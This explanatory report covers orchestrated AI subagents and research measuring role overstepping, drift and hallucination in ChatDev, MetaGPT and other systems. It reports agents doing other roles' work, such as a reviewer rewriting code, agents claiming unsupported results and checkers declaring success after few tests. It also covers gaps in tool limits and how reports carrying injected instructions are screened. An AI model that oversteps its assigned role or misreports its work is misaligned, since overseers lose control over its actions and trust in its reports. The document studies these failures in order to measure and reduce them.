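# Orchestrating AI agents with written specifications: do they reduce drift and hallucination?

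## How an orchestrator works with specified subagents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, which are functions that read a file, search the web or run a command. In a multi-agent system, several agents share one task. Commonly, a model called the orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, and combines what they return. Each subagent has a specification, a standing text that sets out its role, when to use it, its tools, its limits and the form of its output. Builders adopt this arrangement for speed, cost and tidiness, and many also believe that written roles keep a system on task and lead it to invent fewer facts. Testing that belief requires some understanding of how these systems work, because products that use the same terms pass quite different things from one agent to the next.

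### The agent loop

Anthropic makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Agent SDK overview* defines an agent as an application that plans its own steps and calls tools to complete a task. The agent does this in a loop, which Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* breaks into five steps. The software sends the model the user's request, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), descriptions of the tools and any earlier conversation. The model replies with text, requests for tool calls, or both. The software runs the tools and adds their results to the conversation. It then calls the model again and repeats the cycle. When a reply contains no tool call, the loop ends and the software returns that reply as the result.

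Anthropic's example is a request to fix failing tests in one file. On its first turn, the model runs the tests, and three fail. On its second, it reads the code and the test file. On its third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, and on its fourth, it reports in plain text that the tests pass.

Each pass through the loop is one call to the model, and every call includes the full history, according to GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the command-line version of the Copilot coding assistant. So the context, meaning all the text the model is given to produce its next output, grows with every file it opens. The model only requests actions, and the software carries them out or refuses. Anthropic notes that after a refusal, the model receives a rejection message in place of the result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

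A subagent is a second loop that starts from inside the first. To the orchestrator, calling one is just another tool call.

### One small task

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to check that the delivery times are right and the links work on the delivery page before it goes live. The agent has two subagents available, `policy-checker` and `link-tester`.

At this point the orchestrator's context holds the owner's request, its own instructions and a short description of each subagent, but not the subagents' full instructions. In Claude Code, those load only when the subagent runs, according to Anthropic's reference page *Create custom subagents*. The orchestrator matches the request against the descriptions, picks `policy-checker` for the delivery times, and writes a brief, the message that gives a subagent one task. Here the task is to compare every delivery time on the page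 with the courier contract and report each mismatch with its file and line. The orchestrator then writes a second brief for `link-tester` to check the links.

The software starts a loop for each subagent. `policy-checker` searches the contracts folder, opens the courier contract and finds that the delivery time in clause 4 is three working days, not the two listed on the page. It sends only its final message to the orchestrator, not the full text of what it read. `link-tester` reports eleven working links. The orchestrator combines the two reports and tells the owner that the links work but the delivery time is wrong.

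The orchestrator has never seen the contract. If `policy-checker` had made up clause 4, nothing in the orchestrator's context would contradict it, and only opening the file would reveal the error. The wording can also change before it reaches the user, because the parent agent receives the subagent's last message verbatim but may summarise it, according to Anthropic's guide to subagents for developers.

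When the main conversation in Claude Code starts a subagent, the subagent runs in the background by default, so its report arrives in a later turn. A subagent can also start its own subagents, by default down to three layers below the main conversation.

### What a specification contains

In Claude Code a specification is a text file with a block of settings at the top and instructions underneath. An invented one for the delivery page might look like this:

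```markdown
---
name: policy-checker
description: Compares figures on a web page with the contract files. Use before a page goes live.
tools: Read, Grep, Glob
model: sonnet
---

You check figures. You do not edit pages.
For each figure, give the contract file and line that support it.
If no line supports it, write "no source found". Do not guess.
```

`Read` opens files, `Grep` searches their contents, and `Glob` searches their names. The parts of the specification file take effect in different places, and some are more binding than others.

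| Part | What it does | What gives it force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `name` | Identifies the subagent | Software |
| `description` | Tells the orchestrator when to use it | The orchestrator's judgement |
| `tools` | Lists the tools it may call | Software, which withholds the others |
| `model` | Selects the model it runs on | Software, though the orchestrator can choose another for a single call |
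| Instructions | Set its role, its limits and the form of its output | The subagent's own judgement |

A subagent's tool list and its instructions can express the same limit, but the software enforces only the tool list. `policy-checker` cannot use the `Edit` tool because the software never offers it. The instruction "Do not guess" may make guessing less likely, but it cannot prevent it. The subagent's description isn't enforced either. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a specific trigger over a job title, and warns that too many specialists make automatic delegation less reliable.

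One of Anthropic's examples combines the two kinds of limit. A subagent may only read from a database, and its instructions tell it to refuse any request to change data. However, its tool list includes `Bash`, which runs shell commands, and these can also change the database. Anthropic therefore adds a hook, a small script that runs before each command and blocks it if it contains an SQL keyword for writing data. Anthropic calls the hook a backstop in case the subagent attempts a write despite its instructions.

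Enforced limits also have gaps. Anthropic publishes two versions of that script, one that blocks seven SQL words and one that blocks nine, and the shorter list would let a `MERGE` command through. Its sample "read-only" code reviewer lacks the editing tools but keeps `Bash`, which can also write to files. Claude Code ignores a setting whose name it does not recognise and reports no error, and a file without a `tools` line gives the subagent every tool available to subagents, so mistyping `tools:` as `tool:` removes the limit without warning. Switching on a subagent's persistent memory automatically enables the tools for writing and editing files. If the main conversation runs in a mode that approves file edits automatically, the subagent does too, whatever permission mode its specification sets.

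For anyone who tests specifications, the file is a poor guide to what a subagent could do, because the software's settings during the run determined which tools it had.

### Three ways of passing context

The first way is to start the subagent in a fresh context with a brief, as in the delivery example. This is called context isolation, and Claude Code's subagents work this way by default. The parent's conversation, its tool results and the files it has read do not carry over. According to the newer wording of Anthropic's developer guide, the brief's text is the only content the parent passes on. The subagent therefore has to rediscover or guess whatever the brief leaves out.

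A "fresh" Claude Code subagent normally starts with more than its specification and brief. It also receives a snapshot of the code repository's state and the project's `CLAUDE.md` files, which hold standing instructions for every agent on the project. A builder can leave out most of the `CLAUDE.md` text with one setting. Otherwise, two "isolated" subagents receive the same instructions, and a mistake in them reaches both.

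Claude Code also screens the reports that subagents return. A report may include web page text that imitates a message from the user or the software. Before the orchestrator reads the report, Claude Code inserts a backslash into such imitations so that they read as ordinary text. The report arrives under a header stating that any instructions or approvals inside it carry no authority from the user. The scan does not assess whether the content is malicious or true.

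The second way is to pass the whole conversation to the next agent. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a page in the documentation for its agent toolkit, describes a customer-service agent that can call a tool named `transfer_to_refund_agent`. The refund agent then takes over and sees the entire previous conversation, unless the builder adds a filter. An OpenAI comment in the toolkit's source code describes the same default. After a handoff, the specialist is responsible for the next reply, whereas an orchestrator that calls a specialist as a tool remains responsible for the reply itself. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* presents the choice between these two arrangements as the first design decision for a builder.

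Other vendors' tools work similarly. Docker's *Handoff Tool* distinguishes a command that delegates a subtask and collects the result from one that hands the live conversation to another agent. In Oracle's agent toolkit, the receiving agent gets the full message history and a record of the tools already run, which keeps it from repeating an action such as a payment. The drawback is that the receiving agent starts with pages of text in which "the assistant" was a different agent with a different job. It seems plausible that this makes it more likely to act in the previous agent's role, but only an experiment could show that.

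In Claude Code, a fork inherits the parent's whole conversation, system prompt, tools and model, and returns only its final result. It therefore has neither a fresh context nor its own specification. A handoff also keeps the conversation history, but the new agent has its own instructions. Claude Code now lets the model start forks on its own by default, so some "subagents" in recent records may be forks rather than isolated workers with their own specifications.

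The third way is a shared board or file. In Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a lead agent and its teammates each have their own context, but they share a task list and message one another through mailbox files. A teammate that finishes a task can claim the next free one without asking the lead, and a file lock stops two teammates from claiming the same task at once. The feature is experimental and off by default. In this setup, text that one agent writes enters another agent's context mid-run without an orchestrator trimming it first.

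A specification also applies differently when its agent works as part of a team. Claude Code applies the tool list to a teammate but leaves the messaging tool available even if the specification forbids it. If the teammate runs in the lead's terminal window, Claude Code adds the specification's instructions to its default system prompt. In a separate pane, the instructions replace that prompt, so the same file produces a somewhat different agent.

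Isolated subagents and teams are also becoming harder to tell apart. Anthropic's practical guide says that subagents cannot talk to one another, but the current reference page says that they can if they have names and the messaging tool. What an agent could read therefore depends on the particular run and can't be inferred from the architecture's label.

### Drift, hallucination and role adoption as things to count

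Builders use these words loosely, but a test needs definitions that two people would apply in the same way to the same trace, the full record of a run with its messages, tool calls and results. Identifying which subagent produced a message is easier, at least in Anthropic's developer kit, where each message from inside a subagent has a `parent_tool_use_id` field that identifies the call that started the subagent.

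Drift is an agent's growing departure from its assigned task, role or way of working during a run. A reader can measure it by marking each step as within or outside the assignment, then comparing the early part of the run with the late part. In a run of 60 steps, the agent has drifted if one of the first 20 steps falls outside the assignment, then three of the next 20, then eight of the last 20. If four fall outside in each third, the agent follows its assignment poorly, but no worse over time, so a remedy for drift would probably not help.

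Hallucination is content that a model states as fact without support in its sources or in what actually happened. For example, "All tests pass" is a hallucination if the trace contains no test run, or contains one that failed. Counting hallucinations per claim is better than counting them per answer, since a system that writes longer answers has more chances to go wrong. If a subagent such as `policy-checker` invents clause 4 and the orchestrator repeats it, it makes sense to count one hallucination, attribute it to the agent that introduced it, and record separately whether it reached the user.

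Role adoption means that an agent acts as another agent, or as the user, instead of in its assigned role. Each message or action in which this happens counts as one instance. For example, if `policy-checker` writes "Approved, publish the page", it has made a decision that belongs to the owner. Role adoption between two agents in conversation is called echoing. Role overstepping is a related term, and means that an agent does something that another agent's specification reserves for that agent. If the shop also had a `page-editor` and `policy-checker` rewrote the page, `policy-checker` would have overstepped, even if it still described itself as the checker.

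An agent can overstep under this definition only if it has a specification, so a system without specifications gets a perfect score of zero. Measuring drift has a milder version of this problem, because a detailed specification gives a strict reader more rules to find broken. A fair comparison judges both systems against the same list of requirements, drawn from the task and fixed before anyone reads the traces.

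### The claim, and what usually comes with it

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* comes close to claiming that the wording of specifications reduces drift and hallucination in an orchestrated system. When one agent would have to switch between conflicting behaviors, such as being patient with customers and strict about code, the article recommends separate agents with tailored system prompts. It says this gives "more consistent results" but provides no measurements. It also reports that some teams spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that better prompting of a single agent worked equally well.

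A developer who introduces specified subagents nearly always changes four other things at the same time, and each could reduce errors even if the specifications were blank.

Context isolation may well help an agent stay on its task, whatever its instructions, because the agent has less irrelevant text in its context. In Anthropic's customer-support example, a single agent has more than 2,000 tokens of order history in its context while it tries to diagnose a technical fault (a token is a word or part of one). If a subagent looks up the order instead, the main agent receives only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs.

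A specification can also limit which tools a subagent has. In Anthropic's experience, agents often struggle to choose the right tool once they have 20 or more. In its example, a single agent in a business system has over 40 tools and confuses similar operations on different platforms. The remedy is to split it into specialists with "focused toolsets and tailored prompts". Anthropic writes that this resolves the selection errors, but the toolsets and prompts change together, and the shorter tool lists alone would be a good explanation for the improvement.

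Multi-agent systems also use more computation. In Anthropic's testing, they typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. A single agent with that budget could reread its sources, or try the task several times and keep the best attempt. Not all of the extra tokens go into useful work, however. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Still, the gap is large enough that any comparison has to report the token budget on each side.

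The fourth is checking by a second agent. Anthropic finds that a subagent whose only job is to test or validate another agent's work helps across many kinds of task. Such a checker can remove invented claims before the user sees them, so the final answers improve even if the agent that writes them invents as much as before. Anthropic warns that checkers tend to run one or two tests and declare success, and it recommends explicitly instructing them to run the complete set. If that instruction works, the specification's wording does improve the answers, but by changing what the checker does, not how the writing agent behaves.

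A builder might measure 20 unsupported claims per 100 from a single agent, then switch to specified subagents with a checker and measure 12. The drop of eight combines the effects of five changes (wording, isolation, tool limits, computation and checking) and their interactions, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. Wording might account for all eight points or none, or it might have added two while the other changes removed ten. Repeating the comparison would measure the total drop more precisely but would not separate these effects.

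To measure the effect of a subagent's instructions, an experimenter has to keep everything else the same. For `policy-checker`, that means comparing two versions with the same description, tools, model, brief, token budget and checker, where one has the full instructions and the other has a single neutral sentence. If the descriptions differed, the orchestrator would send the two versions different work. Any difference in results beyond chance is then due to the instructions, but only in that system and on those tasks. The same instructions might have more or less effect in a longer or more crowded context.

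A single-agent baseline tests whether dividing the work helps at all. One agent gets the same task and tools as the multi-agent system and, ideally, the same amount of computation. If the experimenter also puts the text of every specification into that agent's prompt, both setups have the same wording, so the comparison measures only the effect of dividing the work.

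## ChatDev: written roles removed, overstepped and trained in

ChatDev is an open-source system in which language-model agents play the staff of a small software company. A user types a request such as "develop a Gomoku game", and the agents design, write and test the program. In *ChatDev*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) deleted the roles from every agent's prompt to see what changed. This comes close to isolating the effect of a specification's wording, although they measured the quality of the software, not drift. In 2026 two other groups counted how often ChatDev's agents do work that belongs to another role, and tried to reduce it.

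### A company of paired conversations

ChatDev has no orchestrator model. Its developers fixed the division of work in advance as a "chat chain" that runs through design, coding and testing. Coding is split into writing the program and completing it, and testing into a code review and a trial run, which makes five subtasks in all. Two agents handle each subtask. An instructor sets out what to do, and an assistant replies with a solution. They talk until they agree, but the software ends the conversation after ten rounds or once two revisions leave the code unchanged. *Think-on-Process* (2024), a later paper that builds on ChatDev, lists seven roles: chief executive (CEO), chief product officer (CPO), chief technology officer (CTO), programmer, reviewer, designer and tester. An agent's role may change from one phase to the next.

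In ChatDev, both agents in a pair read their whole current conversation, but only the agreed solution passes to the next phase. Qian and colleagues chose this arrangement so that later pairs would not have to read pages of earlier discussion.

Each agent's system prompt covers the aim of the subtask, the agent's role, its tools, the rules of the conversation, the conditions for ending it and a list of things to avoid. Qian and colleagues adopted this format because agents that only exchanged replies ran into "role flipping", repeated instructions and fake replies. ChatDev's prompts therefore had safeguards from the start against agents taking on each other's roles, and the rates of overstepping that researchers later measured occurred despite these safeguards.

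### Deleting the roles

For their tests, Qian and colleagues built a set of 1,200 software requests, the Software Requirement Description Dataset (SRDD), and ran every agent on GPT-3.5. They scored the programs on three measures. Completeness is the share of programs without placeholder code, and executability is the share that compile and run. Consistency is the similarity between the embeddings of the request and the code, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Quality is the product of these three scores.

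| Version | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full ChatDev | 0.5600 | 0.8800 | 0.8021 | 0.3953 |
| No questions before answering | 0.4700 | 0.8400 | 0.7983 | 0.3094 |
| No roles in the prompts | 0.5400 | 0.5800 | 0.7385 | 0.2212 |

Deleting the roles lowered quality more than any other change tested, including stopping after the first draft of the code (0.2512). Most of the loss was in executability, which fell from 88 programs in 100 to 58, while completeness hardly changed. The three scores in each of the lower two rows multiply to 0.315 and 0.231, slightly more than the printed quality, but the order stays the same.

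The agents' conversations suggest why. One programmer built graphical interfaces when its role included a preference for them, and command-line programs when it didn't. A reviewer whose role called for careful bug detection was more likely to find bugs, while a reviewer without a role made general comments that led the programmer to change little.

The role texts contained design preferences and review standards as well as a division of responsibilities. A single agent might have delivered the same benefit if the user had put "build a graphical interface" in the request. The experiment is good evidence that the content of the prompts affected the software, but weak evidence that separate roles kept the agents on task, because Qian and colleagues did not count departures from the task. They also report significance tests for the comparison with rival systems but not for this one.

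Qian and colleagues observed behavior that looks like drift, though they treat it as a benefit. The agents' conversations often led them to add features that the request had not specified, such as a graphical interface or harder levels in a game. Many users would welcome these additions, but someone who wanted a small script might not.

The comparison with a single agent doesn't show whether dividing the work helped. GPT-Engineer, which writes the program in one step, scored 0.1419 for quality and used about 7,200 tokens per program, while ChatDev used about 22,900. Qian and colleagues did not give GPT-Engineer a matching budget for revising its work.

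### Asking before answering

ChatDev's other contribution is "communicative dehallucination", in which the assistant asks the instructor for missing details before acting on an instruction. For instance, it might ask for the exact name of an external software library and the class it needs from it. The assistant changes the code only after the instructor replies with a specific suggestion. In an ordinary exchange, the assistant would answer the instruction directly and have to guess anything left vague. The pair deals with one problem at a time, over several rounds, during code completion, review and testing.

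When Qian and colleagues switched this off, completeness fell from 0.56 to 0.47 and quality from 0.3953 to 0.3094. The extra questions seem to have helped, mainly by getting the programmer to finish functions it would have left as placeholders. But they also added rounds of conversation, and Qian and colleagues did not test agents with the same number of extra rounds and no questions.

Qian and colleagues use "hallucination" for more than unsupported content stated as fact, and include code that is incomplete, does not run or does not meet the request. The most frequent error in their test runs, at 45.76%, was a module that Python could not find, and they attribute such errors to the model's tendency to overlook basics such as import statements. Omitting an import is not much like inventing a clause in a contract. The mechanism is also limited against invented facts because the instructor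 runs on the same model as the assistant. If neither has had access to the library's documentation, the instructor may just supply a made-up name with more confidence.

Qian and colleagues call the questioning a deliberate "role reversal", since the assistant briefly acts like an instructor. ChatDev's procedure assigns that turn to the assistant, so it does not count as role adoption in the sense used here. Anyone labelling the traces by tone alone would probably mistake it for role adoption.

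### MetaGPT's written procedures

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, made a similar claim about another simulated software company. When one model's output becomes the next one's input, an early fabrication can lead to further errors, which they call cascading hallucinations. Their remedy is a set of written procedures modelled on those of human firms. Agents acting as a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality-assurance engineer work in a fixed order. Each hands over a document in a set format, such as a requirements list or an interface definition, instead of chatting as ChatDev's agents do. The documents go into a shared pool, from which each agent takes what its role needs.

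On seven programming tasks, human graders gave MetaGPT's programs 3.75 out of 4 for executability and ChatDev's 2.25. MetaGPT's programs needed an average of 0.83 manual corrections, against 2.5 for ChatDev's. Most of the difference in corrections came from MetaGPT's ability to run its own code rather than from its written procedures. A version that had the procedures but could not run its code still needed 2.25 corrections. The number fell to 0.83 when Hong and colleagues let the engineer agent write tests, run them and repair the code up to three times. They added this step because agents in the earliest versions had overlooked errors during review, a failure the researchers blamed on hallucination.

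The procedures may have helped executability more, since it already scored 3.67 without the test runs. That score also comes from the seven tasks, and the same version averaged 3.36 across all 70.

Hong and colleagues also varied the number of roles, on two tasks. An engineer alone scored 1.0 for executability and needed ten corrections, while a team of four scored 4.0 and needed 2.5. But each added role brought another agent and another document, and the cost rose from about $0.92 for the engineer to $1.39 for the team, so the result reflects much more than wording. They did not count invented claims or follow one from agent to agent in any of these experiments, so the cascade is a plausible but unmeasured explanation of why the documents might help.

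Each team found its own system better than the other's. On SRDD, MetaGPT's quality score was 0.1523, less than half of ChatDev's. The teams used different tasks and measures, and the underlying model probably mattered too. Hong and colleagues report that MetaGPT's executability on five tasks was 3.8 with GPT-4 but 2.8 with GPT-3.5, the model Qian and colleagues used.

### Counting the oversteps

Neither team counted how often its agents kept to their roles. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for ChatDev in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*. They started from disobeying the role specification, a failure named by a Berkeley team that had also tried changes to ChatDev. They ran ChatDev with two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B (7 and 8 billion parameters), on 500 test tasks from SWE-Dev, a benchmark of feature requests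 for existing software.

Most of the overstepping happened while the CEO and CPO agents were discussing the requirements, so Zhou and colleagues focused on that conversation. It is meant to end with a decision written after a fixed marker, which they took as a sign that both agents had kept to their roles. They counted a task as overstepping if an agent crossed its role boundary at least once in ten turns. The agents overstepped in 46.4% of tasks with Qwen and 43.4% with Llama.

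The marker is only a rough sign of whether an agent kept to its role, because an agent can keep to its role but format the marker wrongly, or do its partner's work and still close the conversation properly. Zhou and colleagues also report overstepping rates that accept badly formatted markers, and the rate for untrained Qwen is 67.0%. This is hard to interpret, because accepting more markers should lower the rate.

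### The role clarity score

A yes-or-no count can't directly guide a model's training, which needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's weights. Zhou and colleagues therefore built such a quantity from text similarity.

They turn everything an agent wrote in a conversation into one embedding, and each role description into another. The cosine similarities between every agent's behaviour and every role description form a table, S, with a row for each agent and a column for each description. A softmax then converts each row into positive numbers that add up to 1. Lowering the softmax's temperature, τ, exaggerates the differences within a row.

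If each agent's behaviour matched its own description and no other, the result would be the identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting I therefore leaves only the deviations. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, reduces these to one number, and the score is:

```text
M = softmax(S / τ) − I        (softmax taken row by row)
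C = 1 / (1 + ‖M‖)             (‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm)
```

Suppose the CEO's messages have a similarity of 0.8 to the CEO's description and 0.5 to the CPO's. The CPO's messages have a similarity of 0.6 to the CEO's description and 0.7 to the CPO's own. With a temperature of 0.1, the softmax gives:

| Messages from | Similarity to CEO role | Similarity to CPO role | Softmax, CEO role | Softmax, CPO role |
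| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEO | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| CPO | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.269 | 0.731 |

Subtracting the identity matrix leaves −0.047 and 0.047 in the CEO's row, and 0.269 and −0.269 in the CPO's. The squares of these four values add up to about 0.149, whose square root is 0.386. Dividing 1 by 1 + 0.386 gives about 0.72. Nearly all of the shortfall from 1 comes from the CPO, whose messages resemble the CEO's description almost as much as its own.

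If two agents' messages are equally similar to both descriptions, every softmax entry is 0.5, the norm is 1 and the score is 0.5. If the two agents swap roles completely, the score is about 0.33. Five indistinguishable agents also get 0.33, so scores from teams of different sizes are not comparable. The score also depends heavily on the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the similarities in the example give 0.53 instead of 0.72, even though the agents' behaviour is the same.

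### Training the roles in

Zhou and colleagues ran ChatDev with Qwen on SWE-Dev's training tasks and kept only the conversations in which both the CEO and the CPO followed their roles and the required format. They then fine-tuned a model for each role on these conversations using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones.

They also added a penalty to the usual training objective. Each agent's penalty is the negative logarithm of the softmax entry for that agent's own role. In the example, the penalty is 0.05 for the CEO and 0.31 for the CPO, so training would correct the CPO most.

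| Agents trained | Overstepping, Qwen | Overstepping, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 46.4% | 43.4% |
| CEO only | 40.6% | 0.65% |
| CPO only | 18.0% | 15.6% |
| Both | 8.4% | 0.2% |
| Both, without the penalty | 10.6% | 0.0% |

The reduction is very large, and with Llama only one task in 500 still showed an overstep. The penalty contributed little, since fine-tuning on well-behaved conversations alone brought Qwen down to 10.6% and Llama to zero. It is less clear why training the CEO was nearly enough for Llama while Qwen depended more on the CPO. The two agents answer each other, so an overstep by one may well prompt one by the other, and the agent that usually oversteps first could differ between models.

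The penalty did change the clarity score, which rose with training from 0.5328 to 0.9079 for Qwen and from 0.5007 to 0.8530 for Llama. After training without the penalty, the scores were 0.5208 for Qwen and 0.5296 for Llama.

### Similarity of text and conduct

Those last figures are the best evidence against using the clarity score to measure how agents behave. Before training, the Llama agents overstepped in 43.4% of tasks and scored 0.50. After training without the penalty, they did not overstep in any of 500 tasks but scored 0.53, close to what two indistinguishable agents would get. The score changed in response to the penalty, which rewards a closely related quantity, but hardly changed when the overstepping stopped.

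Another weakness of the method is that training can raise the score by changing how the model represents a message, even if its wording stays the same. Zhou and colleagues embed the role descriptions with the original model but embed the agents' messages with the model they are training, and their algorithm uses the trained weights for the final score too. Embedding the messages from before and after training with one independent model would remove this problem.

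Text similarity is also a questionable measure of what an agent does. *Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ChatDev, whose code reviewer is instructed only to comment and suggest changes. The reviewer found that a program for displaying cultural facts lacked its main function, suggested revisions, and then overstepped its role by writing a new version of the code itself. A reviewer that stopped after the suggestions would have stayed within its role but used much of the same vocabulary.

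Yang and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o all the role descriptions and asked it whether the agent had performed another role's work. Discussing that work, or suggesting what the other role should do, did not count. They also labeled samples from three roles themselves, without seeing GPT-4o's answers, and found 96% to 100% agreement across those roles.

Using this judge, Yang and colleagues found overstepping in 42.67% of tasks with ChatDev and Qwen2.5 7B on SRDD. Zhou and colleagues report 81.33% for the same system, model and benchmark. Yang and colleagues also included the reviewer, which should have raised their figure. The two groups' settings may have differed in other ways, but I expect much of the gap comes from how each group detected an overstep.

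Across 2,000 SWE-Dev tasks, ChatDev's CEO overstepped its role in 35.7%, the CPO in 31.9% and the code reviewer in 18.5%, while the CTO, programmer and tester each did so in less than 1.5%. MetaGPT had a similar pattern, with the product manager at 19.2%, the project manager at 15.7% and no other role above 2.1%. The agents that overstep are mostly those whose job is to plan or comment. One plausible reason is that the model tends to produce the finished program whatever its role, which isn't overstepping for a programmer.

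Both ways of counting rely on reading what agents wrote. In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead restrict what agents can do. They point out that prompts usually specify roles without access controls to enforce them, so a team can pass a test because one role did another's work. In their benchmark of 931 task instances, the operating system separates a planner, an executor and a verifier, so that no single role can do all three of reading the full requirements, changing the files and certifying the result. These restrictions make some kinds of overstepping impossible, and the system could log any attempts.

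### Why the software improved less

Zhou and colleagues also ran their trained agents on SRDD. Overstepping fell from 81.33% to 15.54% with Qwen and from 62.25% to zero with Llama. What they call the task success rate rose only from 0.6769 to 0.6909 and from 0.6174 to 0.6763. (The three scores behind the Llama baseline average 0.6189, which would make its gain slightly smaller.)

The "success" score is the average of completeness, executability and consistency, so a program can score well without doing what the user asked. Qwen's programs already ran 97.13% of the time before training, which left almost no room for improvement. After training, they ran 95.61% of the time, while completeness and consistency each rose by about three points.

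The training also changed only the CEO and the CPO, who talk before the programmer writes any code. The programmer was still an untrained 7B or 8B model. If it can't write a working database query, a better discussion of requirements won't help it much. Some oversteps are probably harmless, because the programmer may receive the same requirements even when the CEO settles a question that belonged to the CPO.

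Yang and colleagues found a larger benefit when they repeated this kind of fine-tuning. With ChatDev and Qwen, overstepping fell from 42.67% to 11.50% and the average quality score rose from 0.7552 to 0.8302. About 60% of that rise came from consistency, which measures similarity between texts. They also report that tasks with overstepping scored 20.75% lower on quality and took 86.24% longer than tasks without it. This does not show that overstepping caused the difference, since a difficult request could lead to both an overstep and a poor program.

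One of their experiments shows that fewer oversteps don't always mean better software. Their own method adds a role-specific adjustment to the model's internal activations as it writes, and strengthens that adjustment when a detector signals likely overstepping. This reduced the overstepping rate to 7.75%, with a quality score of 0.8383. A constant adjustment reduced the rate further, to 5.92%, but with a lower quality score of 0.8207, and the agents sometimes produced meaningless text.

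All these rates come from small models. Yang and colleagues found overstepping in 55.9% of tasks with a model they list at 2.5 billion parameters and in 35.8% with one of 14 billion. The decline suggests that larger models keep to written roles better, but extending the trend to the models behind current coding agents would be a guess.

### More wording instead of training

The most useful result for builders who cannot retrain a model comes from a condition that Yang and colleagues included only for comparison. They left the model unchanged and added three things to the prompts of the roles that overstepped most: a reminder to stay within the role, an example of good conduct and an example of overstepping. Both examples came from other tasks.

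With ChatDev and Qwen, this reduced overstepping from 42.67% to 25.92% of the 1,200 SRDD tasks, a little over half the reduction that fine-tuning achieved. Quality rose from 0.7552 to 0.8125, about three quarters of the gain from fine-tuning. Token use fell from 37,700 to 31,900 per task, so extra computation can't explain the improvement. With MetaGPT and Llama, overstepping fell less, from 25.33% to 18.75%.

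This is a cleaner test of wording than deleting the roles, because the agents, their order of work and the model stayed the same, and the added text concerned role boundaries, not what kind of program to build. The test can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the two examples, and it didn't measure hallucination. Even with the longer prompts, ChatDev's agents overstepped in about one task in four.

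## What 1,642 annotated runs show about role and task specifications

Across a wider range of systems, agents that disobey their roles seem to be a small part of what goes wrong. In the University of California, Berkeley study *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) labelled the failures in 1,642 runs of seven open-source multi-agent systems, including ChatDev. Agents disobeyed their role in only 1.5% of the failures and disobeyed the task in another 11.8%. Yet a popular summary of the study is that 79% of failures are "specification problems". These figures differ because of what the study's categories contain.

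### How the failures got their labels

Six people first read traces of 150 runs from five of the systems, without a fixed list of failures to look for. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each reader spent over 20 hours on them. The team used their notes to draw up a list of 14 kinds of failure, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

Three annotators then labelled 15 runs independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. In the final rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The three had spent about ten hours discussing their disagreements, so annotators new to the definitions might agree less. On runs from two other systems, the kappa was 0.79.

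OpenAI's o1 model labelled most of the runs because labelling them all by hand would have taken too long. Given the definitions and some worked examples, o1 agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people had marked 83% of the failures it reported. A few wrong labels could noticeably change the share of a rare failure, such as disobeying a role, but would hardly affect that of a common one.

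The agents ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and CodeLlama 7B, all of which are now old. Most of the runs came from three systems that have no orchestrator in the sense used here. AG2, a toolkit that the team used for maths problems, supplied 597 runs, MetaGPT 430 and ChatDev 330. Systems with a central coordinating agent, such as Magentic-One (195 runs) and HyperAgent (30), account for only about one run in six.

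### The fourteen failures

| Category | Failure | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.4%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
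| | Derailing from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

A single run can contain several failures, and the shares add up to 100%, so they are proportions of all failures found, not of runs.

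Disobeying the task specification means ignoring a requirement in the request. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a Wordle game with a new five-letter word each day, and it wrote one with a fixed word list.

An agent disobeys its role specification when it neglects the responsibilities or limits of its role, and it may then behave like another agent. In ChatDev, for example, the CPO sometimes ended a conversation without the CEO's agreement.

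Repeating steps means redoing finished work for no reason. HyperAgent has a planner that directs a navigator, an editor and an executor. While working on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, the planner produced the same opening analysis twice, word for word.

An agent loses history when recent parts of the conversation drop out of its context, or when it acts as though they had. One HyperAgent executor found that a code library was not installed and switched to another, but later went back to the missing one.

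Failing to recognize when to stop means the agents carry on after they have finished, or after it is clear that they can't finish.

Only the first two are failures to follow a written specification. The rest may have nothing to do with how it is written. For instance, if the software cuts off old messages to save space, an agent can lose its history regardless of its instructions.

The taxonomy is only partly useful for judging drift. Its closest category is derailing from the task. In one AG2 run, the question was how much a man had spent on livestock. The assistant correctly worked out $4,500, but then calculated what he had left and gave $5,500 as its answer. The label applies to a whole run, so it doesn't show whether departures from the task became more frequent as the run went on.

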